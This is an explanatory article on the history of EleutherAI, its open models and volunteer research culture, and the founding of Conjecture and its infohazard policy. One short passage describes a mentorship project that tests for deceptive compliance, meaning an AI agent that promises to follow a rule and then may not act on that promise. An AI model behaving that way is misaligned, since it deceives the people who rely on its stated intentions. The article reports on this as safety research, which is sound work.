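# EleutherAI and the AI safety groups and researchers that came out of it

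## What is EleutherAI and how did it begin?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that studies large language models and gives away its models, training data and code. It began in July 2020 as a volunteer group on Discord, a chat platform. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it to make an open copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper that May but had not released. The volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3, but they trained some of the largest openly available English models of their day. Several of them left to start or join other organisations, some of which work on AI safety.

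### Language models, and why GPT-3 was out of reach

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It can write whole pages by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. What the model has learned is stored in numbers called parameters, or weights. To set them, developers run the model over a very large body of text, the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model, alter it, and inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

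GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that this was ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its parameters for every token. Brown, Mann and colleagues, who wrote the paper, were most interested in how little instruction the model needed. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with no further training. Smaller versions gained less from the same examples. Researchers who wanted to study this behaviour therefore needed a big model, which hardly anyone outside a few companies had.

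OpenAI kept the weights to itself. From June 2020 it offered access through an API, a service that lets users send text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service, which is impossible once the weights are public. The API opened as a private beta. By September, an academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". That month OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive.

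Even applicants who got access to GPT-3 could use it but not inspect its weights. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires those weights.

### July 2020

The idea came up on 3 July 2020 in the developer Shawn Presser's Discord server. According to EleutherAI's retrospective of July 2021, one member, half joking, pointed to a paper that seemed to bring very large models within reach, and another replied "this but unironically". Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs, chips made for machine learning, from an earlier project on GPT-2. By their own account, the group did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. On 7 July they moved to their own server, which they called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

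*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. Anyone could join the server, read the discussions and help.

### The Pile and the models

The volunteers needed training text for a copy of GPT-3, and OpenAI had not shared its own. The usual substitute was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but the volunteers looked at a sample and were appalled by the quality. They put together their own collection instead and described it in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a paper posted on New Year's Day 2021. The collection contains 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up about 18% and biomedical papers another 14%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy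 company Enron. Some of the better sources are repeated in each pass through the data, with Wikipedia appearing three times.

To test the mixture, Gao and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile models predicted text better on all 22 of the Pile's components. This is roughly what one would expect, since the test text also came from the Pile, but they also report gains on separate benchmarks. One component, Books3, made up about 12% of the mixture and came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. It later drew copyright complaints. EleutherAI has since helped build a successor, the Common Pile, from openly licensed text.

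The first models from this work were two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained them on Google's chips, using a software library they hated, and regarded the models as practice. The finished weights sat on hard drives for months. When Black announced their release on 21 March 2021, the interest surprised everyone.

GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. Ben Wang wrote new training code for it, which InfoQ (2021) reported to be 125% more efficient than the code the team had used for GPT-Neo. Wang said the model performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

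To train larger models, the group needed more hardware than Google was lending. On 2 January 2021 Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had joined the previous summer, announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs (the chips used to train most large models) for a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return the group would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the model's weights, and work on a compressed version that would be cheaper to run. Neither side paid the other. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project for most of the year.

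The deal eventually produced GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained it on 96 Nvidia A100 chips, as they report in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. The team was still working in its spare time, and it had not set aside enough disk space to keep every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) as it wanted to. People had to move the files by hand, and they sometimes forgot, so the run crashed more than once. The team had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving, so they let it run into a second. Some months later, they learned from work at Google's DeepMind that they had by chance used a near-ideal ratio of text to parameters. They released the weights on 9 February 2022. On 32 tests, the model beat FairSeq 13B, the nearest open rival, on 22 and lost on four, with no clear difference on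 the other six.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's size | Who lent the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 0.7% and 1.5% | Google |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | 11% | CoreWeave |

Phang and colleagues also thank Stability AI, Lambda Labs, the archive site The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman for money or computing.

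Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, said that three of the models were each the world's largest open-source language model when released. Phang and colleagues are more careful. They limit the claim for GPT-Neo and GPT-J to English models of the GPT type, and they exclude an earlier 11-billion-parameter model because it performed worse than much smaller ones. None of the models reached the original target of 175 billion parameters, which Leahy had told The Batch, for *Language Models Want to Be Free*, that he expected to match, perhaps as early as that August.

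### Why people who feared AI built one

The founders believed that AI might become very dangerous. In the 2021 retrospective they call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, one of the most important problems of their lifetime, if not the most important. It may seem odd that people with this worry would build a powerful model and hand it to strangers. Members heard the objection often enough to write a reply, which EleutherAI published in 2021 as *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

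The reply is largely that safety researchers need access to large models, because some of their work, especially interpretability, requires the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had done nothing catastrophic, so models of that size looked safe enough to study, and it seemed wise to study them before far more capable ones arrived. The post is explicit that this reasoning has a limit, and that the group would not release a model of "one quadrillion parameters" because no one could know what it might do.

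The post also argues that secrecy had already failed. It estimates that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which revealed that a simple recipe worked if one spent enough money. "The only secret was that it was possible," the post says. It adds that well-funded groups in several countries were already building such models, and that if volunteers with donated chips could do it, almost anyone could. On propaganda and spam, the post compares language models to Photoshop, arguing that society coped with doctored photographs without banning the software and that hiding language models would only delay work on defences.

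The point about volunteers was premature, because the largest model they had built by 2021 had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. The broader prediction was more accurate, since other people had built an open model as large as GPT-3 by the end of 2022.

Leahy argued more modestly to VentureBeat that convincing machine-written text would keep getting cheaper whatever EleutherAI did, and that the group could at most affect whether academics and others with little money could study the models too. Black and colleagues later added that governments and companies were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual, and could afford their own models anyway. They acknowledged that a release might speed up capabilities research but judged the benefits to be larger, which people in AI safety still dispute.

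Some members joined for the engineering rather than for AI safety, and others joined out of boredom or because they could not get into OpenAI's beta. Shivanshu Purohit, who later became one of the institute's leaders, wrote in the retrospective that conversations on the server first got him thinking about AI safety.

### The lull of 2022 and the institute

After GPT-NeoX-20B was released, the server went quiet. EleutherAI's second retrospective calls April to July 2022 an "identity crisis" and attributes it to the departure of its leaders. Leahy and Black had started Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March. Gao and Wang went to OpenAI. Louis Castricato set up CarperAI to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Stability AI hired most of the members who knew how to build image generators. Those who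 stayed were mainly working on other groups' projects, and since people came to the server for the activity, each departure gave the next person less reason to stay. At times the remaining members wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

Biderman also had job offers, but she turned them down because she wanted to keep working on open models. She thought the problem was mostly money, since EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. Over the summer she drew up a plan for a non-profit. She also moved active research back onto the server, starting with Pythia, her own project on how models change during training, and persuaded other researchers to run their projects there. Stability AI paid for a good part of the revival, and some core contributors became part-time employees.

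In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a research institute, with more than twenty regular contributors now working full-time. Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment and Purohit head of engineering. Leahy stepped down as a leader but took a seat on the board. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Friedman and the design company Canva. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that non-profit status made some of this money possible.

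EleutherAI's work also changed. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from being the largest open model to a three-way tie for sixth. Researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for models to study, so its staff could turn to studying models themselves, chiefly through interpretability and alignment research. Open models have kept growing since then. The largest in 2026 have around a trillion parameters, about fifty times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, although many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

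Today EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than in 2023, and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Biderman still runs it. The staff work on open-source AI (datasets, training code and models for others to use), the science of how models learn and how to measure them, and safety. *Deep Ignorance*, one of EleutherAI's safety studies, examines whether developers can protect an open model by removing dangerous material from its training data. Refusal training is a weak defence for an open model because anyone can download and retrain it, but there is less dangerous knowledge to extract if the model was trained without that material.

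The institute also runs programmes for outsiders. It founded the EvalEval Coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, and runs an accelerator with FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. The accelerator supports work on making open models safer during their initial training. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes the institute's summer programme, which is open to people with no research experience.

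The institute still finds it hard to keep trained people. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that employees who left for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had tripled or quadrupled their pay. The institute did not want to compete with those companies at building ever-larger models. By then it also had grants from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network.

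## How did people without credentials learn to do research there?

They learned mostly by watching other people's projects and then taking on a piece of one. EleutherAI ran no courses and set no entrance requirements. It had no formal membership either, so anyone who took part and called themselves a member was one. Phang and colleagues describe the server as public by default. Apart from a few private channels for administrators and moderators, new arrivals could immediately read every channel, including the ones where people planned and debugged the models. Phang and colleagues compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to others at work.

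### From a message to a paper

A project usually began with a message in one of the general discussion channels, prompted by a new paper or a question from an existing project. A member tried a small experiment alone and, if it looked promising and others were interested, asked for volunteers. Once the group knew roughly what it wanted to do, it could request time on EleutherAI's shared GPUs, and it might get its own channel. Other members read that channel to keep up with the project, and some helped with bugs or offered advice. When the group had a result, often a paper, it told the whole server.

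Nobody assigned work at EleutherAI. Its early *FAQ*, which dates partly from October 2020, described a flat structure in which each project had a leader and some core contributors, and the group asked newcomers to speak to those people first. On 2 January 2021, for example, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began to rebuild AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists and chemists joined them, and by June the project group was large enough to move to its own server. The rebuild was still unfinished that July, but several other biology projects had grown up around it.

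Some ideas took far less organising. In 2021 members of the art channel were making pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Adding "3d render" to the caption improved the pictures, so a member called jbuster guessed that "unreal engine", the name of software used for video games, would work even better, and it did. CLIP had learned from images on the internet, where pictures whose captions mention the Unreal Engine tend to be very polished. jbuster posted the first result in the channel, where anyone could copy the trick.

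Phang and colleagues think this speed improved the conversation, because people discussed an idea more seriously when they expected someone to test it soon.

### What a finished paper leaves out

A paper usually presents the version of an experiment that worked. The reader rarely learns how many versions failed first or how the researchers noticed that something was wrong. Students in a university laboratory learn this from their colleagues, and newcomers to the server could learn it by reading the discussions there.

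Almost all of the work happened in writing, so people in different time zones could follow it and newcomers could search months of old discussion. Phang and colleagues believe Discord's joking tone made researchers more willing to post half-tested guesses, details of their code and negative results. Negative results can save a beginner from repeating a failed experiment and show them how an experienced researcher decides to drop an idea, which is hard to learn from published work.

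The team learned several lessons of this kind from GPT-NeoX-20B. It spent two weeks on trial and error getting the network between its chips to work well enough. Then the post announcing the model wrongly reported that it did worse than FairSeq 13B on some standard tests. The team had tested a copy whose separate pieces it had merged into one, and a bug in the merging code had damaged performance. The later paper used results from the unmerged model, but people kept asking why the model had been such a disappointment. EleutherAI described this in its second retrospective as a lesson in getting the first announcement right.

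The same team found that a test score can depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. The recommended way to score MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, is to check which letter, from "a" to "d", the model gives the highest probability. When the team compared the probabilities of the full written answers instead, scores rose by about as much as they would from enlarging a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Anyone who has seen this will be slower to trust a table that compares models from different laboratories.

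Outsiders could even watch GPT-NeoX-20B being trained. The team left the live training charts on a public website without announcing them, partly to see who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, and the other users there ignored the discovery for more than a week.

Members who wanted to learn theory could join a reading group, one of the few activities held by voice. The interpretability group looked for new papers and invited their authors to present them. Another group took newer members through an adapted version of an alignment course by the researcher Richard Ngo. Some members later won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

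### How people got in

Several members described their own routes into research in the retrospectives. Laurence Golding, a bored web developer, found the server through a Reddit post. Golding spent the next month collecting and cleaning text for the Pile, and was surprised by how much drudgery lay behind a published paper. Golding is fourth of the twelve authors on the Pile paper.

Eric Hallahan was an undergraduate who read the server without posting and stayed because, as he told EleutherAI, "it cannot hurt to stick around". About five months later he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, written papers and taken on the website. He became the third author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper.

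Wes Brown knew a lot about high-performance computing and networks but not about machine learning. Brown wanted a program to write stories with, tried GPT-Neo on a small Nvidia computer, and ended up working on NovelAI, a commercial product that ran on EleutherAI's models. When CoreWeave was setting up the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, the project needed someone who understood the network between them, and Brown joined to help. This work led to a career in machine-learning infrastructure.

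Shivanshu Purohit heard about EleutherAI on another Discord server in August 2020, while still without access to OpenAI's API. Purohit doubted that a group of strangers could copy GPT-3 and only watched at first, but later found a first stable job largely through friends made at EleutherAI. Hailey Schoelkopf came through BigScience, a large collaboration on an open language model, where Biderman was also working in 2022. Schoelkopf attributed the opportunity to luck and described people who would share what they knew with anyone willing to learn. Schoelkopf and Purohit then did much of the work needed to finish Biderman's Pythia project.

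Most of these people lacked research credentials, but several already had a skill that a project needed. Janko Prester, a designer and front-end engineer, joked that JavaScript had been the entry ticket, since machine-learning engineers hate it but still need it. Phang and colleagues report that even people with very little background in computer science became core contributors or project leaders within weeks, though they present this as anecdote and do not name the people or say how many there were.

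Contributors also needed free time. When EleutherAI announced the institute in 2023, it admitted that doing research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors". An unpaid apprenticeship is open to anyone in principle, but a student with a free summer can use it much more easily than a parent with a full-time job.

### The costs of working in public

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers who began a project with enthusiasm often stopped contributing, or delivered their part late or not at all. Project leaders could do little about this because they had no salary to offer.

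Outsiders could also take an idea from a channel and publish it without credit. This was a serious worry because a company or a well-funded university group could run the experiment faster than volunteers could. Members sometimes tried to show they had been first by writing up findings on the blog or citing their own tweets, including one of Biderman's about rotary embeddings, a method of encoding each token's position in a text. Phang and colleagues concede that this did not always work, and they accept the loss as a consequence of working in the open.

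They also had no good way to control what people said. EleutherAI could debate for months whether to release a model, but it could not review every message before thousands of strangers could read it. For ideas that could do harm, it relied on members' judgement and community norms. This is a weak safeguard if, as the founders believed, some ideas in AI could be very dangerous.

Other open groups did more of their work in private. Phang and colleagues note that BigScience used an invitation-only Slack workspace, while LAION, best known for its collections of captioned images, had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a private one. They describe ML Collective as mainly a place where researchers find each other and get training. They argue that none of the three was as involved in technical alignment work as EleutherAI.

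The comparison comes from EleutherAI's own members, but BigScience's organisers confirm part of it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that participants could enter only the Slack channels of working groups they had joined. They add that anyone could read the project's working documents by default, so BigScience was less closed than the comparison suggests. It grew from 10 working groups to 30, and participants rated communication between groups much lower than within them. EleutherAI, by contrast, had only a few discussion channels, and people talked over one another in all of them, although Phang and colleagues think this helped members find out what others were doing.

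EleutherAI is no longer the only group that works this way. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) describes a newer project, Marin, that makes its whole research process public from the first day.

### How many people really took part?

The personal stories all come from people who stayed long enough for EleutherAI to ask them, so they don't include anyone who found the discussion baffling and left after a week. Gabriel Syme, who calls himself a novice, praised the server as the best "great filter" for AI research, which implies that many people did not get through.

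EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* currently reports more than 200 active members a month and more than 150 "community researchers". Another page of its website mentions a dozen or so regulars, presumably a stricter count. Neither page gives the number of people who have joined the server, so the figures don't show what share of them contribute.

Some comparable groups have published better numbers. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to its published work for 365 of them, or about 30%. SpeakLeash, a Polish group that builds language models, told Linåker and colleagues that it had over 3,500 passive members on Discord and 100 active ones, so just under 3% were active. By an old rule of thumb for online communities, 90% of people only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% do most of the work. *OpenClaw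 AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, uses this rule as a benchmark for human communities.

BigScience's share is high partly because it includes anyone who made a traceable contribution over more than a year, and because its organisers recruited people with relevant expertise. EleutherAI let in anyone who was curious, so its share is probably closer to SpeakLeash's, though this is a guess.

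Research on other groups suggests that removing barriers does not by itself turn readers into contributors. For *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other open collectives. The leaders regarded silent reading as normal and useful, but many newcomers needed more than access. At The Turing Way, whose volunteers write a handbook on good practice in data science, an experienced member often had to guide newcomers through the software before they could make a first contribution. In BigScience's closing survey, participants complained that people who joined late struggled to find their way among so many channels. But only 24 participants answered the survey, and they too were probably the more committed ones.

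Linåker and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside account of EleutherAI. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, including one who represented EleutherAI. That developer said outsiders rarely contribute code to GPT-NeoX, the institute's training software, because few people have the expertise. The core team also has the final say over changes to GPT-NeoX and the LM Evaluation Harness, a program for running standard tests on language models, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users.

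Volunteers have more freedom elsewhere on the server, where they can start independent projects in their own channels. Sometimes the staff like an idea but have nobody to run it, so they ask the person who suggested it to lead. The interviewee defended this mix of central control and freedom, having found BigScience's committees slow and too inclined to compromise. This is an insider's account, but it makes clear that being able to read a project's channel never gave volunteers a say in its decisions.

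### Beginners, then and now

EleutherAI seems at first to have become less welcoming to beginners. Its early FAQ welcomed contributors "of all backgrounds and experience levels". Its current website says the server is for research-level discussion and asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

Yet the FAQ already contained a similar warning. In answer to a question about how to get into AI, the group said that the server was for research, not teaching. Beginners could read along and discuss subjects they knew about, but they should take basic questions to other servers, which EleutherAI listed. The group welcomed people who could already do something useful. In 2020 that covered a wide range of jobs, from scraping web pages to contributing knowledge of a language other than English. An institute with paid staff and widely used software has fewer such jobs for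 strangers.

By 2025 people with no research experience were still arriving and offering to help, and nobody had a good way to get them started. A conversation about this in the server's off-topic channel led to the institute's Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), which matches newcomers with experienced mentors. The organisers put the first edition together for August 2025 at short notice and with no budget. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects, two of which stopped after the first week.

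In a retrospective published in May 2026, EleutherAI reported that 99 participants, 70% of those accepted, were still active at the end. Some continued for months afterwards, and their work led to at least four conference workshop papers, on subjects including piano music and spatial errors in image models. Most of the participants involved had not published before. These figures are much better than EleutherAI's figures for the open server, but they describe a different group of people, since the organisers had already rejected at least seven in ten applicants.

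The 2026 edition offered 16 projects. One, on deceptive compliance, was designed to test whether an AI agent that promises to follow a rule does so. The plan was to give the agent a scenario containing a rule, have it state what it intended to do, and let it use mock tools, such as one for submitting orders. Participants would then check whether its actions matched its promise. To prepare, they read earlier papers and wrote a few simple mock tools of their own. This approach breaks research into steps that a competent programmer can manage, with a mentor choosing the question.

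MATS, a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, also pairs newcomers with mentors, but it requires a much larger commitment from both.

| | SOAR 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Place | Online | Offices in Berkeley and London, with housing |
| Size | Room for 26 to 71 people | 120 fellows |
| Support | A mentor and credit on published work | A mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing |
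| Selection | Ability to contribute to a chosen project | A general application, then further assessments for some mentors |

MATS can also place fellows with established teams, including Anthropic's alignment researchers and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it offers some fellows an extension of six months or more. Fellows can treat research as a summer job. SOAR's mentors ask for 6 to 30 hours a week, and EleutherAI's call mentions no stipend, so participants need another source of income.

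Anyone may apply to SOAR, but 15 of the 16 projects in 2026 called for experience with Python, the main programming language of machine learning. Most also called for some familiarity with PyTorch or a similar library for building models.

SOAR led directly to MATS for at least one participant. Charles R. W., who had a background in physics, took part in SOAR in 2025 and became a MATS fellow soon afterwards. He thought that without SOAR he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI".

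## Why did two founders leave to start Conjecture?

Leahy and Black left because they no longer thought volunteers on a public server could solve alignment. They wanted to pay people, organise their work and keep some results secret. Their co-founder was Gabriel Alfour, a programmer who had started a cryptocurrency consultancy in France. According to a biography in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, Alfour began to worry about advanced AI after trying GPT-3, joined EleutherAI and met Leahy there.

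They formed their company, Conjecture, in London between late 2021 and March 2022 and announced it on 8 April. Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni, along with independent researchers such as Adam Shimi. The company started with three founders and five employees, though Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, remembered seven people in a "tiny, oxygen-deprived coworking space".

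### What the server could not do

One problem was that unpaid people won't do dull work they don't want to do, as EleutherAI admitted in its second retrospective. A company can assign someone the kind of chore that the GPT-NeoX-20B team kept forgetting.

The founders also thought that hard problems needed a more structured organisation. They later wrote that this was a major reason for starting a company "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute".

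Biderman's non-profit later worked on both problems while keeping its research public, so neither required secrecy. Leahy's third reason, which did require secrecy, is what really separates Conjecture from the institute EleutherAI became.

That reason was infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Leahy worried mostly about ideas that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He thought alignment researchers were almost certain to stumble on such ideas. For example, someone trying to understand how a network works might notice a way to train it more efficiently. Leahy thought EleutherAI's members had done remarkably well at not promoting everything they found, but that such an open community could keep only so much from spreading.

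A reader asked why the founders hadn't joined an existing safety team with its own computers. They answered that their research plans were too different, and that newcomers can't walk into a laboratory and ask for a team to work on their ideas.

Leahy at first said that he and Black would keep helping to run EleutherAI, and that its progress did not seem to be slowing. The server's quiet spell began that same month. When he formally stepped down in 2023, he told EleutherAI that it had given him the skills and friendships he needed for the next step, but that alignment was still far from solved.

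### Investors instead of grants

Conjecture is a for-profit company, which was unusual in AI safety, where small groups relied mostly on grants. Its first investors included Nat Friedman, who had also supported EleutherAI; Daniel Gross; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Two others came from cryptocurrency: Arthur Breitman, a founder of Tezos, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed that November.

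The founders explained why they chose venture capital over grants in an online question session that Conjecture held on 9 and 10 April. They had wanted about eight figures straight away. Grantmakers usually gave much less, especially to unproven teams with odd ideas, and attached more conditions than the venture capitalists did. The founders expected AGI soon, so they did not want to grow slowly. Within five years, they hoped to be able to use a billion dollars to fund many small teams, each trying a different approach to alignment. They said they would change their plans if grantmakers offered them $200 million a year.

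In 2022 the company raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) write that they still gave priority to the usual alignment funders, which took far longer than they expected. They also spent months making their research easier for funders to follow, which slowed the research. In hindsight they wished they had built products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital.

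The founders kept complete control of the company. They held a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy was the only board member and would have three votes if the board grew. They had told investors they meant to keep this control indefinitely.

### The infohazard policy

Conjecture announced from the start that it would be non-disclosing by default, meaning it would publish nothing until an internal review had approved it. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, set out the rules. Conjecture hoped that publishing them would make it easier to hold the company to them, and that other organisations would adopt or improve them.

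The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. Three of Conjecture's five examples are obvious: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern techniques that others have already published. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses one to speed up training, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the idea.

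Every project has one of three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
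| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture treats the step as permanent |

Leahy is the infohazard coordinator and has access to every secret and private project. If he can no longer serve, the role passes to Alfour, then Black, then Shimi. When a project begins, Leahy and its leader discuss what it covers, what people have already written down about it, and who knows or ought to know, and then they choose a level. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy needs a good reason to refuse. Any project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret.

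If an engineer on a public project thinks of an experiment that might also make training faster, the engineer should take the idea to the project leader or to Leahy before discussing it more widely. They may then set up a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the idea is. Members of that project can tell colleagues outside it only that they work on something secret. Before adding someone, they consult the project leader and give all the current members a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto a newcomer even if every member approves.

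If the idea proves harmless, the members can release it in the two steps shown in the table. The second step requires them to consult people outside the company. Conjecture was considering several well-known alignment researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but had not yet confirmed anyone. The copy on Conjecture's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), also requires outside consultation but names no reviewers.

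Conjecture uses a probability calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own staff. If each person has probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets, and people leak independently, the chance that *n* people all keep them is *p* to the power *n*. For 30 people, that chance is 4% if each is 90% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 74% at 99%. For five people who are each 95% reliable, it is 77%, which is why Conjecture limits how many people know each secret. The reliability figures are illustrative, but smaller groups are more likely to keep secrets at any realistic values.

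Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including the founders. Leahy judges whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour does if Leahy is the suspect. The company promises to be lenient about honest mistakes because it wants people to report them. It wrote the rules mainly to prevent accidents and left defence against spies to a separate policy.

Under the policy, staff should also discuss secret and private projects aloud where possible and avoid writing things down. People at EleutherAI worked in nearly the opposite way, and beginners there learned by searching months of old messages. Conjecture recognized that secrecy had drawbacks. It wrote that sharing ideas makes researchers more effective, and that its young, mostly immigrant employees relied on one another for company and would find it hard not to talk about their work. It considered giving some projects a trusted confidant who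 would know the project's general subject but no technical details.

Most of the document explains how to handle a suspected infohazard. Apart from its five examples, it offers little help in recognising one.

### Had Leahy changed his mind?

Leahy argued for secrecy because nobody can take back a publication. A company that is unsure whether a result is dangerous can hold it for a month and still publish it afterwards. Leahy expected to release much of the interpretability work eventually, and wanted each release to be a deliberate decision.

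This is a good argument for pausing before publishing, but a weaker one for a long pause, because other researchers can't check or build on work they haven't seen, and time matters a great deal to people who expect AGI soon.

Several readers asked how a founder of EleutherAI came to run a company with these rules. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and had always weighed the benefits and risks of each publication. This is fair for finished models, since the group had said in 2021 that there were some it would not release. But its everyday discussions were public before anyone had assessed them, so the new rule was a much bigger change for ideas than his answer suggests.

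Leahy's views were also more consistent than they look. In the question session, the founders repeated EleutherAI's old argument that the danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible. If so, releasing the weights of a type of model that everyone already knows how to build adds little danger, but revealing a new way to train models faster could add much more. That argument doesn't explain why Conjecture also decided to keep its own models private by default. Leahy had become more cautious about releasing models, though he left room for exceptions.

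### Doubts about profit, control and secrecy

The company's website at first called it "an artificial general intelligence company". A reader asked how it would avoid adding to the race to build AGI, and how it would convince its rivals that it was not competing. The founders conceded the wording was "overzealous" and promised to change it. They admitted they had no reliable way to prove their intentions, beyond stating them publicly and acting on them.

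Others worried that products would take time and money away from research and make the AI race worse. The founders answered that separate teams would build ordinary business software on top of the company's internal models. They thought existing AI made so many products possible that they could earn a profit without advancing the state of the art. On pressure from investors, they said their backers were more interested in progress than in early profits.

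These answers did not satisfy Ben Pace, who had met the founders in California. In November, the company reported that it was setting up a product arm called Lemma Labs, and Pace commented on Leahy and colleagues' retrospective that this could be "the beginning of the end". He thought the company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that alignment work would suffer in the meantime.

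The founders' control of the votes was meant to protect the company from its investors, but it placed no check on the founders themselves. One reader asked what would keep Conjecture working for humanity if it built AGI first. Leahy replied that he would gladly bind himself if he could, but that no reliable mechanism existed and most attempts were "security theater". He could only point to his record and promise to stay in charge. The reader trusted Leahy at the time but was less sure what he would be like in several decades. The founders also acknowledged that some people in the field had concerns about their record at EleutherAI.

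Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge any of this. In the same session, someone asked whether interpretability tools developed for current models would work on more general systems. The founders said they would, but that their reasons might be infohazardous and would have to go through internal review before they could share them. Another reader later asked how the review had turned out. A third worried that a new, secretive organisation would make it harder for alignment researchers to talk to one another. The founders said they wanted close contact with other groups and were already approaching them. They later argued that organisations with similar secrecy rules could speak more freely with each other, because each would know what the other was allowed to repeat.

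The policy itself drew more practical criticism. A reader from Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disliked the unanimity requirement and predicted that outside reviewers would take months over decisions that should take days. The reader suggested that reviewers agree to answer within a month, and that Leahy answer simple requests on the same day. The reader also thought it unwise for Leahy alone to hold all the secrets, since he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another reader pointed out that the unanimity rule makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, even though widely known secrets are the hardest to keep. Conjecture had promised to review the policy every quarter and revise rules that did not work.

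### Did other organisations adopt the policy?

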